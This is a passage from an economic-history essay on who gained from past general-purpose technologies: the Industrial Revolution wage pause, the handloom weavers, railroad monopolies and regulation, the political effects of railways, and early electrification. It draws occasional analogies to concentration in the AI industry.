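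The model reproduces the timing of the pause, which Allen did not build into it. But he chose its parameters to match the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, and the low elasticity follows from the change in shares between those years. If labour's share did not fall, the model loses most of its support.

### Did labour's share fall at all?

Nicholas Crafts, the economic historian who measured steam's slow start, thinks that workers' share of income hardly changed. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020, published in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022), he first corrects Allen's headline figures. By Allen's own method, output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and the wage index that Allen actually used rose by 18%, not 12%. With the corrected figures, a workers' share that started at 60% would fall to 51%, a decline about two-thirds as large as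 Allen's figures imply.

His more important objection concerns prices. A real wage is a money wage divided by a price index, and there are two sensible indexes. Dividing by consumer prices shows what workers can buy with their pay, while dividing by the prices of the goods they make shows what labour costs an employer relative to the price of what the employer sells.

Suppose a mill worker makes 20 yards of cloth a week, which the mill sells for 10 pence a yard, and earns 120 pence. Leaving aside the cost of yarn, labour gets 60% of the 200 pence. New machinery then doubles output to 40 yards, and competition halves the price to 5 pence. The mill still takes 200 pence a week and, if it still pays the worker 120, labour's share is still 60%. Measured in cloth, the wage has doubled from 12 yards to 24, in line with output. But the worker spends most of it on bread and rent, which cost as much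 as before, and is barely better off. Anyone who compared the wage in bread with output in cloth would wrongly conclude that labour's share had halved to 30%.

Allen had to make this kind of comparison in 2009 because nobody had yet published a yearly index of output prices. Using one published in 2015, Crafts finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 44%, wages measured in output by 40%, and wages measured in consumer goods by 27%. Workers' living standards therefore grew more slowly than output per worker, but labour's share of income barely changed.

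| Labour's share of British national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's 2009 data | 56.5% | 55.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Gregory Clark | 58.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Crafts took Allen's figure for 1800 as his starting point, which is why the two agree in that year. Crafts's series jumps to 65% in 1850 and drops back to 60% in 1860, which looks more like measurement error than a real change. But new estimates that Allen himself published in 2019 support Crafts's series, putting labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Allen based them on social tables, which are lists that observers at the time made of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned.

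Even on Crafts's figures, capital owners' share of income rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to 17%. But in his account the gain came from landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". Industrialists gained on either account, but it is still disputed whether they did so at the expense of workers or of the old landed elite.

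Some of the benefit also went abroad. British export prices fell so far relative to import prices that a given quantity of exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. Foreigners who wore Lancashire cotton were among those who gained most from the machines that made it.

Gregory Clark, an optimist among economic historians in this debate, thinks that workers gained more than anyone else. He estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and that output grew much more slowly than Crafts and others believe. Allen disputes both estimates. Clark's original price index gave bread and flour only 18.5% of a working family's budget, compared with about 30% in the standard index, and he based this partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. He also inferred bread prices from wheat prices, although there are good records of what bakers charged. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024),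 in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that Clark later gave bread a larger weight but kept the inferred prices.

Clark's high estimate of national income in 1801 makes later growth look slow. The estimate relies on the rents of newly let charity property. New tenants paid more than existing ones during inflation, so Allen thinks these rents overstate the average. He adds that using Clark's wage series makes the pause milder but doesn't eliminate it.

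*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) offers a different reason for optimism. Most wage series start from day rates, so historians have to guess how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that the older series understate earnings during the Industrial Revolution. By Crafts's calculation, their figures imply that real earnings rose 35% between 1780 and 1840. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data or Clark's to other series, but using either would raise labour's share further.

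Crafts is more convincing than Allen about labour's share, because he measures wages and output in the same prices, but consumer prices are the right choice for judging whether ordinary people had reason to be angry. On the series that both Allen and Crafts use, a typical worker's pay bought only about 12% more in 1820 than it had fifty years earlier.

### The handloom weavers

An average can also hide a disaster for some workers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules needed only 300. Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, so mechanised spinning created a boom in weaving, as Acemoglu and Johnson describe. Many former spinners became weavers, and between about 1780 and 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a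 four-day week.

The early spinning machines differed in who could own them. The spinning jenny was small enough for a cottage, whereas Richard Arkwright's water frame was suited to a factory. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee in 1780 that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patented machines mostly in the hands of the rich. Both kinds of machine raised output, but a family with a jenny could work on its own account, while a factory owner decided who used the machines and on what terms. The jenny gave families some independence, but only while a small machine could compete with a large one. Similarly, owning an open-weight AI model is worth much less if the biggest developers' models do the same work far better or more cheaply.

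*The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) argues that hand-loom weavers' high earnings made it worthwhile to develop a machine to replace them, and that even a fairly inefficient power loom could pay for itself. Weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 by 1830. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee estimated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Cotton factory workers did not share in the industry's success either. They earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820, although prices were somewhat higher in 1820.

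Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but the timing suggests that it was only part of the cause at first. Piece rates began to fall soon after 1800, yet Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when there were still 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so newcomers kept arriving, and by 1820 there were 56,000 more handloom weavers than in 1806. This overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay. Power looms then made recovery impossible, with at least 100,000 of them at work by 1833.

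Weavers found it hard to leave the trade. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. An independent weaver who took a mill job also had to work long hours under supervision and lost standing. Mill owners in the same district agreed not to hire one another's former workers, while the law barred workers from joining together to bargain. Fewer than 10% of men could vote. Weavers petitioned Parliament without success, and their anger fed the campaign for a wider vote. Soldiers attacked supporters of that campaign at Peterloo, in Manchester, in 1819.

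Crafts accepts that mechanisation devastated the weavers, but he doesn't think they were typical. Between 1798 and 1846 the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% to 15.4%, which he takes as a sign that the economy was creating new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks became important only with the railways in the 1830s and were not widespread until after 1850. Either way, the new jobs available by 1846 were little help to weavers whose incomes had collapsed thirty years earlier.

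### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, changed his mind about machinery during the weavers' decline. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) did not mention that machines might harm workers, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew this view in a new chapter of the third edition in 1821. In a letter that year, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

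Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the power loom changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. A new theory probably didn't, since he had already heard the economist John Barton's argument against machinery in 1817 and rejected it. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief, where he would have heard a great deal about workers who could not earn a living. But this evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has found a record of the moment he changed his mind. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues read the new chapter as less gloomy, because Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually to more demand for labour, which is close to the mechanism in Allen's model.

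Ricardo's letter also contains an early version of the leverage view's main premise about AI. The weavers' experience is not a test of that premise, because the power loom took over only one trade, and almost all other work in the country still needed human labour.

### How much of this was steam?

Steam played only a small part in the British economy before 1830. In 1800 British steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower and water wheels 120,000, and even in 1830 steam made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Crafts points out that all the major advances in textile machinery were first developed for other kinds of power, hence the name of Arkwright's water frame.

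The pause was at its worst between 1800 and 1830, when, by Allen's figures, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow at all. Steam accounted for only about 3% of that growth in output per worker. Its contribution peaked after 1850, when wages were rising about as fast as output. If the pause is a warning, it is about mechanised textiles, factories and a fast-growing population rather than steam, the most famous general-purpose technology of the age.

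Steam had a clearer effect on the size of workplaces, and the best evidence comes from the United States. *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth* (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2007) uses census records of individual manufacturing plants from 1850 to 1880. The proportion of workers in steam-powered plants rose from 17.7% to 50.9%, although only about a fifth of plants used steam by 1880. Over the same period, factories, defined as plants with at least 16 workers, increased their share of manufacturing employment from 61.5% to 77.4%.

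Steam suited big plants. A large engine produced more power from each ton of coal than a small one, and a plant with several boilers could clean one while the others kept running. Steam also let a mill grow beyond what its stream could power. But an engine needed people to feed and maintain it, a heavy overhead for a workshop of three. Atack and colleagues find that steam-powered factories had about 20% more value added per worker than similar unpowered factories with as much capital per worker. Among smaller plants, the difference was about 4%, which could have been due to chance.

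They calculate that the spread of powered machinery accounts for about half of the growth in factory employment, but warn that this estimate is probably too high because other changes at the time also favoured large plants. Better transport, for instance, would have let a factory sell over a wider area however its machines were powered.

Much of a factory's advantage came from how it organised work. In one case recorded by the US Department of Labor, two men in a workshop made a plough in 11 operations, which took 118 hours of labour. A factory with 52 workers divided the job into 97 tasks and needed 3.75 hours of labour. Steam helped with 72 of those tasks, but the division of labour was itself a large change.

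In *'Mechanization Takes Command'*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020) tried to separate the two using the department's records for more than 600 products. On average, machine production cut the time for equivalent work by about 85%. To isolate the effect of power, they sorted tasks by whether engineers around 1890 knew how to mechanise them. A machine could easily dip an object, for example, but inspecting one still needed human judgement. They attribute about a third of the time saved to steam and water power. The rest presumably includes the effects of finer division of labour and better tools.

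These figures show how production moved out of workshops, where the owner often worked at the bench, and into places where most people worked for someone else. They are little evidence of whether a few firms came to dominate an industry, since a factory of 16 people is far from a monopoly. The move to factories made workers more dependent on employers, but it also brought them together. The owner of a plough factory had far more to lose from a walkout by 52 people than a blacksmith did from a quarrel with his assistant.

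### What each view can claim

Cheap cloth and the long rise in British wages after 1840 support the diffusion view. In Allen's model, high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages, so early concentration might correct itself. But this took decades. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 by 1840, and the later prosperity can have done little to make up for the years in between.

The weavers, who could neither vote nor legally bargain, are better evidence for the institutions view. But average wages started to grow in the 1830s and 1840s, before most working men could vote and before unions had secure legal standing. Political rights may explain why the weavers bore so much of the harm and why later gains were so large, but they can't easily explain why wages began to rise when they did. Allen's model produces the turning point without any change in the law, but because it leaves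 out laws, it can't show that they had no effect.

The new machines needed people, which is the important fact for the leverage view. The weavers lost their bargaining power because others could do their work more cheaply, but mill owners as a group still needed labour, and each new mill or railway increased the number of workers employers had to hire. The recovery in Allen's account depends on this need for labour. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, investment eventually makes workers scarce and raises their share of income. If machines could replace people so easily that the elasticity was above one, the same investment would push labour's share down further, and reinvested profits would no longer end the pause.

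## Railroads: private monopoly, stronger states and popular movements

Steam raised British productivity most through railways, and railways also concentrated business on a scale no factory had approached. A large plough factory employed 52 people, while the Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 100,000 by the early 1890s. The political effects were more mixed. American railroads bought favours from legislators, and European governments used trains to supervise distant provinces, but opponents of those governments used the same trains to organise.

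### Why railroads tended towards monopoly

A railroad has to pay most of its costs before it carries anything. It buys land, lays track and builds bridges, usually with borrowed money, and it owes interest whether its trains are full or empty. Adding a few tons of wheat to a train that is leaving anyway costs very little. The average cost of carrying a ton therefore falls as traffic grows. One line can usually serve a route more cheaply than two, and most small towns had only one railroad.

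Big cities often had several railroads, and competition between them was unstable. Suppose the Lake line and the River line connect the same two cities and split 400,000 tons of freight a year equally. Each spends $1 to handle a ton. The Lake line also has fixed costs of $900,000 a year and the River line $700,000, mostly interest in the Lake line's case.

| Rate per ton | Each line's income after handling costs | Lake line's profit | River line's profit |
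|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $5 | $800,000 | −$100,000 | $100,000 |
| $3 | $400,000 | −$500,000 | −$300,000 |

At $6 both lines make money. But if the Lake line cuts its rate to $5 and takes all the traffic, it will make $700,000, so it is tempted to try. The River line has to match the cut or lose its traffic, and further cuts follow. A company that stopped its trains would still owe its fixed costs, so any rate above $1 is better than no traffic. In March 1887 a rate war briefly brought the passenger fare from Kansas City to Los Angeles down to $1.

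The Lake line runs out of money first, but its track remains. A court appoints a receiver to keep the trains running, and because the receiver can suspend interest payments, the bankrupt line may be able to charge even less. The price war ends when the two lines agree on rates or come under the same control. If the River line buys its rival cheaply and raises the rate to $7, it will earn $2.4 million a year after handling costs, as long as shippers have no other way to send their goods.

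Railroads first tried to cooperate by forming pools, which were cartels that divided traffic or revenue among their members. But American courts would not enforce the contracts, and members cheated by offering secret discounts. Rate wars did little to help farmers in towns with a single line. A railroad that cut its rates between Chicago and New York could try to recover the money by charging more where it had no competitor, so a short journey sometimes cost more than a long one over the same track.

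### From the Panic of 1873 to seven groups

American railroads borrowed heavily to build new lines until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted to buy, according to EconoFact. Many went bankrupt and brought down a leading bank, Jay Cooke & Company of Philadelphia, whose failure set off the Panic of 1873. In the early 1900s, seven groups of financiers held about two-thirds of American railroad mileage, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway and combined trunk lines in the East. Edward Harriman controlled the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific, and James J. Hill dominated the northern routes.

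Kshirsagar dates this consolidation from 1873, but it took about thirty years, during which the network grew from roughly 70,000 miles to more than 190,000. Much of the merging followed a second panic, in 1893. Morgan, for example, created the Southern Railway in 1894. Repeated crashes, along with the failure of the pools, left a few groups in control of the railroads.

Bankers gained control through the reorganisations. Bondholders accepted lower interest or took shares in exchange for their bonds, and shareholders often had to hand their votes to a few trustees for several years. The bankers chose these trustees, who could then stop a company from starting another rate war. This left very few people in control of the railroads, although thousands of investors still owned them.

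Shipping nevertheless became cheaper. The average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell from about 0.94 cents in 1890 to 0.73 cents in 1900, while wholesale prices ended the decade about where they began. Larger locomotives and heavier trains cut costs, and some competition survived. Kshirsagar points out that even after consolidating, railroad owners struggled to pay their debts, because most of the benefits went to others. An Iowa farmer with access to the Chicago market could specialise and buy machinery, and kept much of the gain.

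This supports the diffusion view about profits but is weaker evidence about power. Average rates don't show what a town with only one line paid, and a railroad with poor profits can still decide whether the town's merchants stay in business.

### Rebates and friendly legislators

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil shows how railroads could help concentrate another industry. A refiner that shipped large, regular quantities could get a rebate, a secret refund of part of the published rate. Some of this discount reflected a real saving for the railroad. Around 1870, Standard promised the Lake Shore railroad 60 carloads a day, which a small refiner couldn't do. The railroad's managers estimated that this steady traffic would cut the round trip to New York from 30 days to 10, so 600 cars could do the work of 1,800.

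The drawback is much harder to defend. A drawback was a payment to one shipper on freight that its competitors sent, like the 20 cents a barrel that the Pennsylvania Railroad later paid Standard. In 1872 three railroads agreed to give rebates and drawbacks to the South Improvement Company, a group of refiners that included Rockefeller. They also promised the group details of its rivals' shipments. Oil producers refused to sell to the members, and the Pennsylvania legislature revoked the company's charter before it had shipped any oil. But in those few months Rockefeller bought 22 of the 26 competing refineries in Cleveland, and the defeat of the scheme did not reverse those purchases.

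Railroads had good reason to seek influence over government because they needed charters, the right to force landowners to sell, and often public land or loans. The Union Pacific's promoters had the railroad hire their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, at inflated prices. In 1867–68 one of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to fellow members of Congress on favourable terms. The scandal broke in 1872. Many railroads also regularly gave free passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors, which cost the railroads little.

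Railroad money bought many votes on particular subsidies, but it didn't give the industry lasting control of the law. Railroad owners wanted different things, and in the 1870s Collis Huntington of the Southern Pacific and Thomas Scott of the Texas and Pacific paid lobbyists to block each other's plans. One of Thompson's interviewees says that the railroads created modern political lobbying and also that they bought Congress "by and large", which is less plausible.

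### What regulation changed

States made the first serious attempts to control the railroads. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which set maximum rates or created commissions to do so. The laws were named after the Grange, a farmers' organisation, but merchants whose towns were losing trade also did much to pass them. The railroads challenged the laws in court and warned that they would stop building in hostile states. Wisconsin weakened its law in 1876, and Iowa replaced its fixed rates with an advisory commission in 1878.

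The railroads lost the main constitutional argument. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about a limit on what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could regulate a private business "affected with a public interest". It applied the same principle to railroads. The Chief Justice told owners who feared abuse by legislatures to seek protection at the polls, not in the courts. In 1886, however, the court barred states from regulating journeys that crossed state lines, so effective control required a federal law.

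Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. The act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates and pools, restricted charging more for a shorter journey than a longer one, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules. The commission was weak at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to set future rates, and by 1905 the commission had lost 15 of its 16 cases before the Court.

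The Hepburn Act of 1906 allowed the commission to replace an unreasonable rate with a lower maximum, and restricted free passes. It also barred railroads from carrying most of the goods they produced across state lines, because several owned coal mines and could favour their own coal. A federal regulator therefore gained real power over rates 33 years after the Panic of 1873. By then the seven groups already existed. The Supreme Court had broken up one of their holding companies in 1904, but most of the consolidation remained.

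Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad leaders were the most important supporters of federal control. Their pools had failed, and they wanted the government to end rate wars for them. In his account, the industry helped design its regulator and so didn't need to capture it later.

Kolko's best evidence is the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on rebates and had the backing of the Pennsylvania Railroad. By then large shippers could force railroads to pay rebates. But the act also helped small shippers, so the railroads' support is not enough to show capture. The law of 1887 fits Kolko's argument less well, since it banned the pools that many railroad leaders wanted to make legal. Edward Purcell found in a 1967 article that merchants, oil producers and other businessmen who felt threatened by the railroads had also pressed for federal control.

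The years after 1906 fit the capture theory even less well. Railroads had campaigned hard against giving the commission power over rates, and the commission used that power against them. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) argues that the commission refused so many rate increases that railroads could no longer raise the capital they needed. How much this contributed to their decline is open to doubt, but a captured regulator would not have acted this way. Capture is easier to see in later changes to the commission's powers. From 1920 it could set minimum as well as maximum rates, and in 1935 Congress extended its control to trucks, which were taking the railroads' freight.

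The American record offers some support for the institutions view because it suggests that voters can restrain a powerful industry, though slowly. It also suggests that a law that at first protects the public from an industry can, a generation later, protect that industry from its competitors.

### Prussia's state railways

Colleen Dunlavy's *Politics and Industrialization* (1994) finds that Prussia at first tended to control its railways less than American states did, although its central government was stronger than that of the United States. American states helped to finance railroads in the 1830s and 1840s and wrote detailed rules into the railroads' charters. Prussia left much of the building to private companies, partly because an 1820 law prevented the king from borrowing without the consent of a national assembly, which he did not want to call.

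Railways eventually forced Frederick William IV to call an assembly. In 1847 he asked a United Diet, drawn from the provinces, to approve a loan for a line to the eastern provinces. Its members refused unless he promised to call them regularly. He sent them home without the money, and construction resumed only after the revolution of 1848 had produced a parliament. The members had used the king's need for their consent to demand a share of power, much as the leverage view would predict.

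The two countries then changed places. American railroads outgrew the states that had chartered them, and the federal government was slow to regulate them. Prussia built more lines itself, supervised the private ones closely, and from 1879 bought most of them under Otto von Bismarck. It avoided private railroad empires like Morgan's and Harriman's. But railroad profits gave the government a large source of revenue that did not depend on new taxes, which weakened parliament's bargaining power over the budget.

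Private rail provision increased leaders' risk of losing office in four European democracies between 1913 and 1981, according to *Private provision of public goods and political survival* (Pfaff and Quiro Flores, 2021). This gave politicians their own reason to prefer public railways, and Pfaff and Quiro Flores think it helps explain why governments nationalised so many public services.

### School inspectors, agitators and separatists

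The route of a railway line within a country sometimes creates something closer to a natural experiment than a comparison of whole countries, which can't separate the effect of railways from the countries' other differences.

Sweden's government, for example, extended its reach through school inspectors. In the 1860s local parishes ran the primary schools. The government wanted permanent schools that taught subjects such as geography and history. Many parishes preferred cheaper travelling schools, and local priests cared mostly about the catechism. Parliament decided in 1861 to appoint national inspectors. One inspector spent 262 days of the following year away from home, often travelling by horse-drawn carriage on terrible roads.

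By 1868 some inspectors could travel by train. The network was still small, and planners had routed the early main lines inland for military reasons, bypassing many towns that wanted them. Across 170 church districts, the average share of children in permanent public schools was 35%. The share was about 17 percentage points higher where both the district and the inspector's home area had a station, and the gap remained large after accounting for income, towns, terrain and distance from Stockholm.

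A station in the district made little difference unless the inspector could also board a train near home, and the train hardly mattered if the inspector lived within 30 kilometres. Districts with a planned but unbuilt line did no better than others. These results make it less likely that modern places simply got railways and better schools at the same time. The effect on geography and history lessons is less certain, and the figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether schools changed after the trains arrived.

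These inspectors could advise a parish and embarrass it in their annual reports, but they could not yet overrule it. Even so, they apparently made people nervous. A stationmaster's son later recalled that whenever an inspector left the station, his father ran to the telephone to warn the schools.

People who challenged the government also used Sweden's railways. *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation* (Melander, 2020) examines whether trains spread trade unions, left-wing parties, temperance societies and free churches, all of which wanted more Swedes to have the vote. By 1910 these movements had about 700,000 members in a population of 5.5 million. Universal male suffrage came in 1911 and female suffrage in 1919, according to an LSE account of the period.

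Melander followed 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910, while Sweden's railway network grew from 6,000 to 14,000 kilometres. The elites who planned railways might have avoided rebellious places, which could bias a simple comparison. Melander therefore used two abandoned plans from 1845 and 1854 that still influenced where Sweden built. He also drew straight lines between the main destinations. Municipalities near one of these hypothetical lines were more likely to get a real railway, for reasons unrelated to their later politics. In municipalities still far from any railway in 1881, closeness to a planned line had no effect on the movements.

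Melander's estimates imply that doubling a municipality's distance from the railway cut its chance of having a movement by about 6 percentage points, a sizeable effect given the average of 51%. He gives the figure as 9 points, but that overstates the effect of an exact doubling because he measured distance on a logarithmic scale. Movements were more common where more passengers arrived, but not where more freight did, which suggests that visiting preachers and agitators mattered more than local prosperity. Railways helped existing movements spread, but better access explains only about 11% of their spread to new municipalities.

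The evidence from Denmark is weaker. In *Tracks to Modernity*, Görges, Rove and colleagues (2025) compared changes in parishes after they got a railway with changes in other parishes over the same years. Population rose by about 6.5%, and work shifted from farming to manufacturing and other trades. They also looked at folk high schools, which taught adults and encouraged civic responsibility, and at assembly houses, where villagers held meetings. Both belonged to a religious and national revival that helped farmers organise cooperatives.

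One method shows that railways made assembly houses more likely, while a newer method, designed for places that got railways at different times, shows an effect on folk high schools but not on assembly houses. After adjusting for other differences between parishes, the newer method shows no statistically significant effect on either institution. Parishes with a railway were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a cooperative creamery in 1915, but that is only a correlation, and creameries needed trains for their coal and butter anyway. The Danish evidence is at best mild support for Melander's result.

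Some challengers wanted to leave the state. In *The train wrecks of modernization*, Pengl, Muller-Crepon and colleagues (2025) matched maps of ethnic minorities' territories across much of Europe with the dates of railway lines. They counted new demands for autonomy or independence, separatist civil wars and successful secessions between 1816 and 1945. In an average year, about 1.1% of these territories had one of these events. A territory's first railway raised the yearly risk by about 1.5 percentage points, or by more than 2 points when estimated with the newer kind of method.

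States might have built railways where they already expected trouble, so Pengl and colleagues simulated the network each state would have built if it had used its actual mileage only to connect as many people as possible. They found a similar result when they used these simulated lines to predict the real ones. The effect was strongest among large minorities and in poor countries with weak governments, many of them in the Russian and Ottoman empires. It appeared mainly in demands and civil wars, and the evidence that railways led to successful secession is less robust.

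Pengl and colleagues also find that a railway could strengthen either the government or its opponents, depending on whom it connected. A line to the capital made it easier for the government to send officials and troops, and a typical improvement in this connection cut the yearly risk of separatism by 0.79 percentage points. Lines within a minority's territory helped its people meet and organise, and a similar improvement there raised the risk by 0.34 percentage points. These estimates rest on stronger assumptions than the main result, but they fit the Swedish findings well.

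### Two comparisons with AI

Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, describes the railroad boom of the 1870s as the last time private capital poured into a new infrastructure technology on a scale comparable to AI investment, around 2–3% of national output. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

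The railroad record supports the warning about timing. Regulation after 1887 eventually limited what the big railroad groups could charge, but it did little to break them up. AI may also be starting from a more concentrated position. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). It took about thirty years and two major panics for seven railroad groups to gain a similar share of the track.

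However, a bankrupt railroad was worth more to its buyer than a bankrupt AI developer might be. The buyer acquired a route that competitors could hardly duplicate and track that would last for decades. AI chips age within a few years, and a failed developer's researchers can go to work for anyone. A bust could still strengthen the largest AI firms, because they could afford to keep investing, even if they bought none of their rivals. A regulator that reviewed only mergers would then miss much of the problem.

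Kshirsagar thinks an AI bust could leave the public worse off than the railroad busts did. Railroads eventually had to charge regulated rates, couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and would have found it hard to take up farming themselves. The big AI and cloud companies face no comparable limits on their prices. They can see which uses of their models are growing, and can then launch competing products.

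This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Railroads charged more to carry a ton of expensive goods than a ton of coal, because the owners of expensive goods could pay more. Some railroads dominated the coal trade along their lines, and others gave Standard Oil's allies information about rival refiners. Congress had to pass laws to stop railroads from taking advantage of their customers. The Hepburn Act's ban on railroads carrying most of their own products would be a strong precedent for stopping AI companies from competing with businesses that depend on their models. The ban goes further than the equal-treatment rule that Ramzanali and Wheeler propose.

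In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Ethan Zuckerman argues that concentrating so much power in the largest AI and cloud companies risks reviving the "tainted democracy" of the Gilded Age, the period of rapid growth and open corruption in late nineteenth-century America. Railroad companies did turn economic power into political favours, and AI companies have similar motives because they want permits, electricity and government contracts.

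But voters in that tainted democracy still won the Granger laws and the Interstate Commerce Act, followed by the Hepburn Act in 1906. Railroad money delayed and weakened regulation but did not prevent it, because farmers had votes, and merchants and oil producers had both votes and money. Zuckerman's analogy therefore implies a long and expensive struggle more than a permanent loss of democracy. It would imply something worse if AI also weakened the people who would have to fight for regulation.

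One reason to think it might is that a company running an AI model can often see what its users ask for and refuse to help, or a government can order it to refuse. Swedish agitators could use the state's own trains to campaign for the vote, and the railway had no practical way of knowing what they would say when they arrived. Open-weight models would give organisers more of the freedom those agitators had, as long as the models were good enough to be useful and people could afford the computers to run them.

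## Electricity: concentrated supply, widespread use

Electricity brought mechanical power to small workshops and produced some of the largest corporate groups in American history. By 1932, three of these groups controlled more than 40% of the privately owned US electricity industry. A generation earlier, a Swedish farmer could buy a three-horsepower motor for less than an unskilled worker earned in a year. The two developments were connected because a small motor was cheap to run only if a large power station supplied it.

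### From one shaft to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

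Manufacturers who switched to electricity first used a motor to turn their old shafts. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Putting a motor on every machine became usual only in the 1920s. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once.

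Saving energy could hardly justify the extra motors, since energy for driving machines made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs. Separate motors also allowed better factory layouts, which were worth far more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, reported that factories often produced 20–30% more after electrifying, with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, but national figures for the 1920s are consistent with them. David and Wright find that the capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during that decade. It had risen in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

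They think electrification added to employers' reasons for keeping experienced staff, because materials moved through the new plants quickly and a disruption was costly.

Electricity appealed to small workshops mainly because it gave them access to power at all. Small steam engines were inefficient, so many small firms had rented space in a big building where the landlord's engine turned a shaft. A power company could supply them anywhere its wires reached. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free of charge. According to *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993), early promoters presented the electric motor as a social achievement that would overcome centralised industry and revive the craft shop.

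That revival was limited, because large factories could use motors too. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, compares manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Cheap motors helped small firms start, but firms that were slow to adopt them could fall behind.

### Why power stations grew

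Like a railroad, a power station has high fixed costs. It also needs less capacity per customer if its customers use power at different times. Suppose a district's homes need 1,000 kilowatts in the evening and 100 during the day, while its workshops need 900 during the day and nothing in the evening. Separate stations for the homes and workshops would need 1,900 kilowatts of capacity in total, but a shared station would need only 1,000.

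Two inventions increased this advantage. Alternating current made it economical to send power over long distances, so one station could serve a larger area. The steam turbine then made large stations much cheaper to build per unit of power than small ones. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities, which meant losing some control over their supply, although they had gained freedom in how they used power.

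### Strikes along the Western Line

Sweden's grid is close to a natural experiment on how electricity affected workers' bargaining power. The state opened a large hydropower plant at Olidan, in the west, in 1908, and soon built another at Älvkarleby, in the east. Planners intended from the start to join the two, and they completed this connection, the Western Line, in 1921. Parishes between the plants got power early because of where the waterfalls were. Across the country, the share of parishes connected to a grid rose from under 5% in 1906 to over 40% in 1916.

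*More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) studies strikes in 2,470 parishes. Its main group is the 192 parishes that had a connection and lay within 60 kilometres of a straight line between the two plants. In 1900 these parishes had slightly fewer farmers than the others, but their workforces were about the same size and they had not had significantly more strikes. The paper compares how strikes changed after connection with how they changed elsewhere, allowing for railways, other power lines, earlier differences in occupations and trends in each county.

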